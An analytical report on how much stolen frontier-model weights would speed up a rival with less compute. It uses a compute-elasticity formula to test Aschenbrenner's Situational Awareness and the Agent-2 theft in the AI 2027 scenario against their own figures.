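# Stolen model weights and the research speed of a rival with less compute

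## What stolen weights give a rival and what they do not

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. A few companies hold the most capable models, and those models now help with AI research, so several forecasts of the competition between the United States and China include a theft of weights. In one of them, AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal a model from OpenBrain, a fictional American company with the best AI in the world. DeepCent, its fictional Chinese rival, then uses the copy for research.

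In this report, the leader is the developer with the best model, and the follower is the rival behind it. A follower with fewer chips normally also has a weaker model, and both slow its research. Stealing the leader's weights gives the follower the leader's model but no more chips. How much the theft speeds up the follower's research depends on how much the model and the chips each contribute to research speed, which nobody has measured well.

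### The file and the know-how

Training is expensive because a developer has to run the model over vast amounts of text and practice tasks, adjusting the weights a little each time. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to the estimate in *AI 2027*. The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the last run of its V3 model used $5.6 million of computing, excluding all earlier research and test runs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares that figure with an analysts' estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with experiments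 taking the rest.

A thief gets the weights without paying to develop the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes the weights as a developer's crown jewels because they are the product of its investment in data, algorithms and computing. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, assumes that the weights are a file of about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also calls a finished model "a large file on a computer" in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

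A rival that steals the weights still needs chips to run the model. The weights have to sit in the chips' memory, and an Nvidia H100, the chip that forecasters use as their unit of computing power, has 80 gigabytes of it. Two terabytes of weights would fill 25 H100s. One such group of chips can serve many copies of the model at once, but the number of copies and their speed depend on the chips available, the *inference compute*. In *Takeoff Forecast*, another supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give OpenBrain the equivalent of ten million H100s in 2027. They estimate that 5 percent of that could run 200,000 automated researchers, each producing about 400 tokens (word fragments) a second, which comes to 2.5 H100-equivalents per copy. A rival with the same weights and half as many chips could run 100,000 copies at that speed if it also used 5 percent of its chips.

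Those copies then need compute to test their ideas. *Experiment compute* is the computing that a developer uses to train and measure trial models, and a stolen file doesn't directly add any. The follower does avoid one training run and can use those chips for experiments instead. If OpenAI's 2024 split is typical, though, moving the whole tenth used for such runs to experiments would increase experiment compute by only about 11 percent.

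The weights file also lacks most of the leader's know-how, including its *algorithmic secrets*, which are unpublished knowledge of how to build and train better models. Dean sets out to protect the ten most important kilobytes of a month's information, and counts security as broken if more than one of them leaks. He thinks around a thousand employees at a leading company could probably reproduce such secrets from memory. (He calls one kilobyte a million times less data than the weights, but the sizes he gives imply a ratio of about two billion.) Secrets are therefore much harder to protect than weights, but a thief also has to do more to use them. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a thief can use stolen weights at once, while a stolen insight improves every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train any.

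Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had learned of it before publication would not have gained a model, but could have improved every language model it built afterward. Stealing weights can also expose some of the methods used to produce them. The difference still matters a good deal to a rival short of chips, because stolen weights spare it a large training run, whereas stolen methods let it train better models with the chips it has.

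### The AI R&D progress multiplier

AI 2027 uses the *AI R&D progress multiplier* to express how much a model helps research. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without. The multiplier includes the time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so it is far lower than the amount of labour the AI supplies would suggest. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI workforce in March 2027 is equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up thirtyfold, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI.

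The multiplier describes the speed of research relative to human researchers working alone. Suppose they would halve the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year. At a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but only until progress reached the same diminishing returns that humans alone would have reached years later.

OpenBrain's multiplier covers only progress in algorithms, meaning better ways to turn computing power into performance. Progress also comes from more computing power, and AI researchers do not speed up the supply of chips, at least in the short run. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms. So when the multiplier reaches 10, half of progress runs at ten times the normal rate and half at the normal rate, for an average of 5.5, which the scenario rounds to "about 5x".

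A rough check supports the estimate that algorithms account for "about half" of progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms have multiplied effective computing by three each year, while the computing used to train frontier models has grown fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, algorithms account for 41 percent of the combined growth. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year, which would raise that share to 59 percent. Epoch AI, in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, warns that changing some of the assumptions can move an estimate by close to a factor of ten, and that much of the measured gain may come from better data or from a few ideas that help mainly at large scale. If scale matters that much, a follower with small training runs would gain less from the same idea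 than the leader does.

The multiplier also depends on what "without AI" means. If each company were compared with itself minus its AI assistants, a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing its human researchers, because hardly anyone would be left to do the work without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this by using OpenBrain's projected staff and compute as the baseline for every company. The follower's multiplier therefore measures how much its AI would speed up research at a company with the leader's resources. It doesn't include a penalty for having fewer chips, so anyone comparing two companies has to add that penalty separately.

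### Equal models, unequal compute

Without theft, a follower's chips limit the quality of its model in two ways. Cunningham and colleagues treat a model's capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so a smaller training run gives a weaker model. Having fewer chips also slows algorithmic progress, which *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes is driven by experiment compute. A follower with few chips therefore trains smaller models with algorithms that improve more slowly, and the resulting models give it less help with research.

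Theft cuts the tie between the follower's training compute and the quality of the model it uses. A single formula can hold what changes and what stays:

follower speed / leader speed = (m(qF) / m(qL)) × (CF / CL)^e

Speed means the pace of algorithmic progress. m(q) is the speed multiplier that a model of quality q gives at the leader's compute, with qF for the follower's model and qL for the leader's. CF and CL are the follower's and leader's stocks of compute. The exponent e is the *compute elasticity*, meaning that with the same model, 1 percent less compute makes research about e percent slower. Theft sets qF equal to qL, so the multipliers cancel and only the compute term remains.

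| Follower's share of the leader's compute | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.4 | e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| One quarter | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| One tenth | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With an identical model and half the leader's compute, the follower does research at between 50 and 81 percent of the leader's speed. The choice of e matters more as the gap in compute widens. At a tenth of the leader's compute, the highest result in the table is five times the lowest.

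The evidence on e is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that researchers at a frontier company would work at 40 percent of their usual pace with a tenth of the compute, which implies an e of about 0.4. They started from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was 60 percent (an e of 0.22), and lowered that percentage because frontier research needs more compute than the work those six do. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI down, uses an equation of the same form with an illustrative e of 0.5, so that four times the compute doubles research speed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) found that labour and compute look like good substitutes under one set of assumptions and almost useless without each other under another, so the data do not rule out an e much higher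 than 0.4.

There is some reason to choose a higher estimate for a company whose researchers are mostly AIs. Kokotajlo and Lifland remark that AIs can make better use of a large stock of compute than people can, and the poll asked about people. Inference compute also matters. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, includes runs in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments instead of going idle. In those runs it used its experiment compute 1.38 times as efficiently as at its ordinary maximum setting, for 53 percent more total cost. The uncertainty range, 0.86 to 2.18, includes the possibility of no gain, but efficiency rose with the amount of thinking across the four settings tested. A follower that has to ration thinking may therefore learn less from each experiment, as well as running fewer of them.

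The formula also separates how much the theft speeds up the follower from how close it brings the follower to the leader, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the leader's model triples its research speed, while the follower has half the compute and a model that multiplies its speed by 1.5. If e is 0.5, the follower moves at 35 percent of the leader's pace before the theft and 71 percent after it. The follower's speed doubles because 3 is twice 1.5, regardless of how many chips it has, but its pace relative to the leader after the theft depends on its share of chips.

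How much stolen weights speed up a rival's research depends on the models the rival already had. In AI 2027, stealing Agent-1, an early model that multiplies research speed by 1.5, could raise China's research speed by nearly 50 percent if China's own models contribute almost nothing. If they already gave a multiplier of 1.2, the gain would be 25 percent. In *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), the AI Futures Project is less optimistic than it was in AI 2027 about how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. A lower multiplier for such models makes stealing one less valuable.

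This is a simplification. Using a single number for compute assumes that both sides divide their chips between thinking and experiments in the same way, and the formula ignores differences in staff and know-how. The leader also keeps improving its model after the theft, and the multipliers stop cancelling once it has a better one.

### Calendar lead and progress lead

Forecasters usually state a lead in months, which can be counted in two ways. The *calendar lead* is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. The *progress lead* is the time the same progress would take at human-only research speed. The calendar lead equals the progress lead divided by the follower's speed relative to human-only research.

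A leader's progress lead can differ from its calendar lead. Suppose the leader does four months' worth of human-only research each month, the follower does two, and the progress lead is 12 months. The follower needs six months to reach the leader's current position, so the calendar lead is six months. In those six months the leader adds another 24 months of progress, which widens the progress lead to 24 months and the calendar lead to 12.

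If the follower steals the leader's model at the start, its speed rises from 2 to 2.83, given half the compute and an e of 0.5. Suppose the theft also erases the leader's whole progress lead on the first day, including its lead in know-how, which is a very generous assumption for the follower. The leader still pulls ahead by 1.17 months of progress every month, even if its own model never improves. After half a year it is seven months of progress ahead, which is a calendar lead of two and a half months.

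When research is fast, a short calendar lead can also mean a large gap in progress. A follower that is two months behind and does research at ten times human-only speed has 20 months of human-speed progress to make up, compared with six months for a follower that is six months behind at human-only speed.

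## Situational Awareness: theft of an automated researcher

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner worries most about model weights being stolen just as AI begins to automate AI research. If China stole a model that could do a researcher's job, he wrote, it could automate its own research even from far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish". That is plausible if China has about as many chips as the United States, but much less plausible if it has far fewer, unless the whole process takes only a few months.

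OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, he launched the 165-page series *Situational Awareness* alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. He therefore had both inside knowledge of the field and a financial stake in it.

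### The automated researcher

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, uses "automated AI researcher" to mean a model that can do the whole job of a researcher at an AI company: read papers, think of questions, run experiments, interpret the results and repeat. All of this work happens on computers, so automating it doesn't require robots. He expected models to match or pass the best human researchers by the end of 2027, though he thought the parts of the job that are hardest to automate might take another year or two. On that schedule, algorithms would improve ten times as fast by 2028, and superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than people, would follow by the end of the decade.

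A company with one such model could run many copies of it. Aschenbrenner assumes the company would have tens of millions of A100s, the Nvidia chips that came before the H100, and that each costs a dollar an hour. At the 2024 price of GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so 30 million chips would produce a trillion tokens an hour. He guesses that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. The chips could then do the thinking of about 170 million people, which he rounds up to 200 million. He sets aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves his headline figure of 100 million researchers. He adds that the company could instead run a million copies at 100 times human speed.

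This figure is much higher than the 200,000 copies that Kokotajlo and Lifland give OpenBrain, mostly because the two are counted differently. Each of their copies produces 400 tokens a second, 240 times the rate Aschenbrenner uses for a human. By his measure, OpenBrain has 48 million researchers.

Aschenbrenner estimates that research effort would increase about a millionfold, but expects progress to be only ten times as fast, because the copies would have no more compute for experiments than people had. He estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by half a power of ten (a factor of about 3.2) each year, so a decade of progress in one year would cut it by a factor of 100,000. He compares this gain to the whole jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Better models would then speed up the research further, and he calls this feedback an *intelligence explosion*.

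Aschenbrenner thinks an automated researcher is worth much more to a thief than a chatbot, because it can work on its own successor. In his view, stealing GPT-4 without the recipe for making it would have done little for China, because it would not have helped China build anything better. He compares the theft of an automated researcher to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made in Los Alamos. The comparison leaves out chips, since a duplicate bomb is as powerful as the original, but a duplicate researcher works only as fast as the thief's computers allow.

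Aschenbrenner describes the stakes as an American lead of one to two years versus one to two months. He shows no calculation, but a tenfold speed-up would produce roughly those numbers. A follower that is 12 to 24 months behind at human-only speed would need only 1.2 to 2.4 months to reach the leader's current position if it began working ten times as fast. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the lead would be two years if American companies locked down their secrets, and gave three months as an example of what might remain after a theft. At ten times the usual speed, three months would cover two and a half years of ordinary research.

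### When weights matter and when secrets do

In 2024 Aschenbrenner was more worried about algorithmic secrets than about weights. He argued that companies were already developing the methods AGI would need, so those methods needed protection from state spies years before the weights did. He thought the weights would matter most once a model could automate research. He still wanted work on weight security to start immediately, because it requires new hardware and data-centre designs that take years to develop.

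Aschenbrenner values the secrets in terms of compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, two years of unpublished progress are worth a computing cluster ten times as large, and four years are worth one 100 times as large. He guesses that American export controls on Nvidia chips make computing only about three times as expensive for China. He also expects companies to run out of useful internet text to train on. He thinks that if an American company found a way past this "data wall" and kept it secret, a rival might be stuck however many chips it had.

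Patel pressed Aschenbrenner on why Chinese researchers couldn't find the breakthrough themselves if it could be written on a napkin, since scientists often make the same discovery at about the same time. Aschenbrenner answered with the example of the German nuclear programme. Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work in a reactor and reluctantly kept the result secret. German physicists had made a faulty measurement of graphite, had nothing to check it against, and spent the war pursuing heavy water instead. This is a good example of secrecy working, but it is only one case, and it depended on the rival making a mistake.

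He is firmer in answering the objection that China would lack the practical skill to use what it stole. *The Free World Must Prevail*, the series' chapter on China, separates the recipe for a model, which a person could explain in an hour's call, from the engineering skill needed for large training runs. That skill is hard to pass on, but Chinese companies already have much of it because they train large models themselves. It would also help a thief act on whatever a stolen automated researcher discovered.

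A thief would still have to train a new model to benefit from stolen secrets, but it could use stolen weights immediately. If it had many engineers and few chips, it would gain a great deal from either, though only the weights would let it join an intelligence explosion that had already started.

### Whether fewer chips slow the thief

In the security chapter, Aschenbrenner does not account for the slower research of a thief with less compute. He writes that a stolen automated researcher is "all they need". To the objection that the United States would stay ahead anyway, he replies that China may be able to "brutely outbuild the US" and may be less cautious. He thus assumes that China will have enough compute, though he allows that America might "squeak out ahead".

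Patel and Aschenbrenner discussed a case in which Gulf states seize a quarter of the world's AI chips and steal the weights, leaving the United States with three times as much compute as they have. Patel asked whether the ratio mattered at all, or whether a country only needed enough chips to run 100 million researchers. Aschenbrenner replied that 33 million extremely smart scientists could do a lot, and that "3x on compute isn't actually that much".

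He is right in one sense. If algorithms improve by a factor of 100,000 in a year, they make up for a threefold shortage of compute in about five weeks. But the shortage also slows the research that produces those improvements, and continues to do so for as long as the race lasts.

The formula from the previous section can show how much this matters. The table uses it to show when the thief finishes, relative to the leader, for different values of the compute elasticity e. This assumes that the leader takes 12 months to make a decade's worth of progress, the theft erases the leader's entire lead on the first day, neither side steals anything afterwards, and the compute ratio stays fixed.

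| Thief's compute | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the leader's | 6 months earlier | 3.5 months earlier | 2.3 months earlier |
| Equal | Same time | Same time | Same time |
| One half | 12 months later | 5 months later | 2.8 months later |
| One third | 24 months later | 8.8 months later | 4.7 months later |
| One tenth | 9 years later | 26 months later | 12 months later |

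If China has as much compute as the leader, Aschenbrenner's conclusion follows, and the leader permanently loses its lead. If China has twice as much, it wins. If the leader has three times as much compute as China, a ratio Aschenbrenner dismissed, it rebuilds a lead of between five months and two years by the end, even though the theft erased its initial lead.

These gaps are proportional to the length of the intelligence explosion. This holds even if research keeps accelerating, provided a given shortage of compute always slows the thief by the same fraction. Aschenbrenner's main forecast is a year, with a range from a few months to a few years. If e is 0.5, a thief with a third of the compute would finish 2.2 months behind in a three-month explosion, which is close to his own figure for a lead after theft. In a three-year explosion, it would finish 26 months behind. The speed of the explosion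 therefore supports his conclusion better than his claim about the compute ratio does.

Aschenbrenner's discussion contains some weak evidence on e. If a million times the effort makes research ten times as fast, and the same relationship holds throughout, cutting the number of researchers from 100 million to 33 million would slow research by only about 17 percent. But the thief also has a third of the compute for experiments, which Aschenbrenner calls probably the most important bottleneck. He expects automated researchers to get ten times as much out of experiment compute by avoiding bugs, testing ideas at small scale and predicting results in advance. A thief with the same model could do the same, so these gains wouldn't change the ratio between the two sides.

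Aschenbrenner also reports an argument for a high e from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside companies produce most of the progress in frontier algorithms. Bradbury thinks this is because the academics don't have enough compute. Aschenbrenner replies that many of them work on the wrong problems and don't know the companies' methods. He adds a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more experiment compute than OpenAI without making much faster algorithmic progress, which would suggest a low e. Neither comparison holds skill and know-how constant, so both are weak evidence about two rivals running the same model.

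### Whether China could outbuild the United States

Aschenbrenner's case for Chinese compute is mostly about electricity. He says China added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, while American capacity stayed about flat. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, his chapter on data centres, he projects that the largest training cluster will need 1 gigawatt in about 2026, 10 gigawatts in 2028 and 100 gigawatts in 2030. The 2030 cluster would hold the equivalent of 100 million H100s, cost over a trillion dollars and use more than 20 percent of current American electricity production. He thinks China could power it much more easily.

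Aschenbrenner was less sure about chips. China could make them with 7-nanometre technology, a generation or more behind the best, and he estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B gave a third to a half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. He thought China could afford the difference, since chips are only 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre and manufacturing is a small part of a chip's price. But he called how many of these chips China could make "a critical open question". Without enough of them to fill its data centres, China couldn't use its spare electricity. If Chinese chips also do half as much work per watt, as he suggested they might, China would need 200 gigawatts to match a 100-gigawatt American cluster.

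Aschenbrenner's dates are also a problem for his argument that China could win by outbuilding the United States. He expects the automated researcher in 2027 or 2028, and told Patel that AGI would probably come from the 10-gigawatt cluster. But he expects China's advantage in construction to matter at 100 gigawatts, around 2030. If the intelligence explosion takes only a year, a thief has to run it mostly on the chips it has at the time of the theft. A slower explosion gives China time to build, but China also falls further behind until the new data centres open. The argument works best if China starts building years before the theft.

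Later evidence has favoured Aschenbrenner on electricity. Fortune (2025) reported an observer's view that power for data centres was no longer in question in China, while the American industry was arguing over grid limits. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, credits him with seeing before most of the industry that power would be a tighter constraint than chips. But Dubach also reports that waiting times for large gas turbines had reached six years, whereas Aschenbrenner had thought America could build the gas plants for a 100-gigawatt cluster in about two.

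### What the lead is for

Aschenbrenner wants a long lead for both military and safety reasons. He thinks a lead of one to three years could matter as much militarily as the technology gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in 1991, and that even a few months might be decisive. For safety, the leader might need either to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure it can control its systems, or to move much of its compute to alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Situational Awareness says a two-year lead leaves room for this, while a two-month lead leaves "no margin at all for safety".

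Aschenbrenner doesn't expect a treaty to provide that margin. Either side could break an agreement in secret and be months ahead before the other responded. He wants the United States to get so far ahead that China knows it will lose, and then to offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules on safety and the spread of weapons.

A theft would make a long pause dangerous even if the thief had less compute. If the thief has a third of the leader's compute and e is 0.5, the leader is 4.4 months ahead six months into the explosion, so a six-month pause would let the thief pass it. The leader could instead move compute to alignment. With three times the thief's compute, it could spend two thirds on alignment and still do its other research as fast as the thief, whatever the value of e. Its lead would not grow, which a government in a race might refuse to accept.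 But Aschenbrenner, by focusing on months of lead, misses that the leader would still have considerable room for safety work after a theft.

### Replies and later evidence

Some critics objected to Aschenbrenner's framing more than to his numbers. *Against Aschenbrenner*, which a writer using the name GideonF posted in July 2024, argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely. This matters here because how much compute a rival gets and how much it spies both depend on how hard it tries. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this. Before publishing his 165-page case for taking AGI seriously, he told Patel that American companies had some protection only because the Chinese government didn't yet take it seriously, and that he wouldn't want to "wake up" the Chinese Communist Party any further.

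In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) questioned the assumptions behind the forecast of AGI by 2027. A later date would strengthen one part of Aschenbrenner's argument, because China would have more time to build data centres before there was an automated researcher to steal.

The most damaging reply is that America's lead may be smaller than Aschenbrenner assumed, even before any theft. He expected freely available models to fall well behind once the leading companies stopped publishing their methods. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts this prediction as his clearest miss and suggests that it undermines his account of the race with China. A rival that already has good models gains less by stealing a better one.

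The scorecard, from June 2026, rates three of his major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. His date for the automated researcher, the end of 2027, was still a year away in December 2026. Models were already doing parts of the job, including choosing which experiments to run, the skill that *TasteVal* measures. This gives his forecast some support, but it is well short of a model doing the whole job without people.

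Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but the prediction is hard to grade because a successful theft might never become public. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo said that security experts at major AI companies assumed China had probably already penetrated their companies and could take what it wanted. This suggests that the experts had little trust in their defences, but it isn't evidence that any particular theft took place.

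In 2024 Aschenbrenner pointed out that Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security in the industry, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a later post that cites his warning, found that AI companies were still far from able to keep out a determined state. It also warns that keeping one out would slow their research a lot, whereas Aschenbrenner uses a 10 percent slowdown as his example. Even a large slowdown could be worth accepting, because a leader that gave up half of a tenfold speed-up would still work at five times human-only speed, far faster than a rival without an automated researcher.

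The highest of RAND's security levels may not be available to American companies in time. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force describes a group of about 40 people trying to make it available within three years. The talk came after Aschenbrenner's essay, so those three years end in the middle of 2027 or later, at most six months before he expects there to be an automated researcher worth stealing.

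## AI 2027: the theft of Agent-2

AI 2027 specifies how much compute the thief has, which Aschenbrenner's argument leaves open. DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's compute when it steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. Six months later, DeepCent is two months behind instead of six. But research is so fast by then that OpenBrain makes more than three times as much progress in two months as it made in six months around the start of 2026.

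The scenario's numbers are mostly consistent with each other if halving a company's compute slows its research by about a quarter. But they don't fit the scenario's own explanation of DeepCent's speed, which, taken literally, implies that halving compute slows research by much more.

### From six months behind to two

In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. AI 2027 measures such gaps by comparing when two companies had equally good models. Its real-world example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. The true gap was probably longer, because OpenAI presumably had something as good as R1 a few months before it released o1.

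"Six months behind" means that DeepCent is where OpenBrain was six months earlier. This *lag* differs from the calendar lead, which is the time DeepCent will take to reach OpenBrain's current position. If DeepCent makes the same progress more slowly than OpenBrain did, the calendar lead is longer than the lag.

The Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research around DeepCent in mid-2026, and its spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, but only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at choosing which experiments are worth doing. DeepCent has a mixture of chip types, but "within a month or so" it runs the model nearly as efficiently as an American company would.

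The stolen copy goes out of date quickly because OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day. By March, OpenBrain has used two new methods to build Agent-3. One lets the model carry its thoughts forward as long lists of numbers instead of written text. The other gives a model extra computing time to find better answers, trains it to reach those answers quickly, and repeats the process. DeepCent gets Agent-2 working well at about the time OpenBrain moves on to Agent-3.

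The table gives each company's AI R&D progress multiplier, where there is one. The figures for April 2027 and both Decembers come from the data behind Dean's security supplement, and the others come from the scenario. The last two rows belong to the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing.

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | DeepCent's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.5x (early in the year) | Chinese companies begin to pool their research | About 6 months |
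| December 2026 | 2x | 1.5x | About 6 months |
| January 2027 | 3x, with Agent-2 | – | About 6 months |
| February 2027 | – | Steals Agent-2 | – |
| March 2027 | 4x, with Agent-3 | Gets Agent-2 running well | – |
| April 2027 | 5x | 4x | – |
| June 2027 | 10x | – | – |
| August 2027 | 25x | 10x; half OpenBrain's pace and half its compute | 2 months |
| September 2027 | 50x, with Agent-4 | – | 2 months |
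| November 2027 | – | – | 3 months |
| December 2027 | 1,000x | 200x | – |

*AI 2027* takes the compute ratio as an input. In August, DeepCent has 10 percent of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain has 20 percent. These shares are based on the projections of chip production and ownership in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025).

### Adding up OpenBrain's progress

OpenBrain's multipliers are enough to check whether working at half its pace would leave DeepCent two months behind. If OpenBrain's multiplier grows by a steady percentage between the scenario's figures for January, March, June and August, the company makes 3.7 months of human-speed progress from mid-February to mid-March, 19.6 months from mid-March to mid-June and 32.7 months from mid-June to mid-August. That is 56 months of progress in six months, with more than half of it in the last two.

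Suppose the theft puts DeepCent level with OpenBrain in mid-February. At half OpenBrain's pace, DeepCent makes 28 months of progress by mid-August, a point OpenBrain reached 1.6 months earlier. The August multipliers, 10 for DeepCent and 25 for OpenBrain, suggest a pace of 40 percent rather than half. At that pace, DeepCent makes 22 months of progress and lags by 2.1 months. Both lags round to the two months in the scenario.

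How the multiplier moves between those dates makes little difference to the two lags. If it stays at each value until the next date, OpenBrain makes only 35 months of progress by August, but the lags are 1.75 and 2.25 months.

The calculation assumes that DeepCent works at a constant fraction of OpenBrain's pace, but Dean's multipliers show that fraction falling. DeepCent's multiplier is 80 percent of OpenBrain's in April, 40 percent in August and 20 percent in December, although the compute ratio hardly changes. So something other than the compute ratio must be making DeepCent fall further behind.

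### Why DeepCent is slower

AI 2027 attributes DeepCent's half-speed progress in August "mainly" to its lack of compute. If compute were the whole explanation, halving it would halve the speed, a compute elasticity of 1. The multipliers instead give a pace of 40 percent with half the compute, an elasticity of 1.3. Both are far above the 0.4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland guess in their supplement to the scenario.

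An elasticity that high would also undermine OpenBrain's multiplier of 25. One of the estimates behind that figure starts with a company whose researchers think 30 times faster but have no extra chips, so they have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that the company would keep 22 percent of the thirtyfold gain and work about seven times faster, though their formula gives 26 percent, or nearly eight times. They then add the benefits of more and better researchers. With an elasticity of 1, the shortage of compute would cancel the whole gain from faster thinking, and with 1.3 it would make the company slower than before.

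A simpler explanation for DeepCent's multiplier of 10 in August is that it is two months behind OpenBrain, which had the same multiplier in June. This lag alone accounts for the difference between DeepCent's 10 and OpenBrain's 25, without any direct effect from a shortage of chips. Yet having half the chips ought to slow DeepCent directly as well.

Whether DeepCent's 10x multiplier already includes the effect of having less compute depends on what the multiplier compares. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as the speedup DeepCent's AI would produce at OpenBrain, though they say they are unsure about this definition. On that definition, with half of OpenBrain's compute and an elasticity of 0.4, DeepCent works at 7.6 times the speed of OpenBrain's researchers without AI, or 30 percent of OpenBrain's pace in August. The same reduction applies if 10x compares DeepCent with its own researchers working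 without AI, since they also have half as many chips as OpenBrain's.

10x may instead be DeepCent's real speed, with the shortage of chips already included. DeepCent's pace is then 40 percent of OpenBrain's, which is closer to half than under the first reading. But to reach that speed with half the chips, DeepCent would need a model that gives 13x at OpenBrain, about as good as the one OpenBrain had in early July, so the lag would be 1.4 months. The second reading therefore comes closer to the pace, but only the first fits the lag.

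Including progress from growing compute doesn't solve the problem. If both companies' compute grows at the normal rate and that growth supplies half of normal progress, OpenBrain's overall progress in August is 13 times normal. DeepCent's, taking its 10x at face value, is 5.5 times normal, or 42 percent of OpenBrain's.

Sabotage explains a small part of the gap. Dean estimates that American cyberattacks lower DeepCent's multiplier by 10 percent in August, so without them it would be about 11. (A footnote applies the 10 percent to OpenBrain's multiplier instead, but his text and table have the Americans doing the greater damage.)

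### How a shortage of compute becomes a lag

The most likely way to reconcile the figures is that DeepCent's shortage of compute slows its research mostly indirectly. After the theft, DeepCent has OpenBrain's model but fewer chips, so its research is somewhat slower and it gets each better model later than OpenBrain did. While OpenBrain's multiplier is rising quickly, even a slightly older model means a much lower multiplier. On this reading, compute is the main cause of DeepCent's slow pace, as AI 2027 states, even though the direct effect of having fewer chips is modest.

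The size of the direct effect can be estimated from the published multipliers. DeepCent reaches 4x in April, a month after OpenBrain, and 10x in August, two months after. It therefore takes four months to go from 4x to 10x, compared with OpenBrain's three. If both companies had equally good models at each stage, DeepCent worked at 75 percent of OpenBrain's speed with half the compute. That gives an elasticity of speed with respect to compute of 0.42, almost exactly the guess in the supplement.

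This checks whether the scenario is consistent and is not evidence about real research. The match could also be partly luck, because the multipliers and lags are round numbers. If the August lag were two and a half months instead of two, the elasticity would rise to about 0.7.

The next table shows the effect of other elasticities. DeepCent starts level with OpenBrain in mid-February and repeats each step of OpenBrain's progress, with the same models, but more slowly because it has half the compute.

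| Compute elasticity | Lag in August | Multiplier of DeepCent's model | DeepCent's speed in August, compared with OpenBrain's | DeepCent's progress since the theft, compared with OpenBrain's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 months | 15x | 49% | 61% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 months | 13x | 39% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 months | 11x | 32% | 46% |
| 1 | 3 months | 7x | 15% | 26% |

An elasticity of 0.58 would produce a lag of exactly two months. If DeepCent makes no progress in the first month, while it is getting Agent-2 to run well, an elasticity of 0.32 would produce the same lag. The supplement's guess of 0.4 lies between these values. An elasticity of 1, which progress at half the pace seemed to imply, would leave DeepCent three months behind with a 7x model, or three and a half months behind if it lost the first month.

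The last column also suggests that "half the pace" works better as an average since the theft than as a comparison of speeds in August, although the scenario seems to mean current speeds. With an elasticity of 0.4 or 0.5, DeepCent makes about half as much progress as OpenBrain over the six months, but by August it is only about a third as fast.

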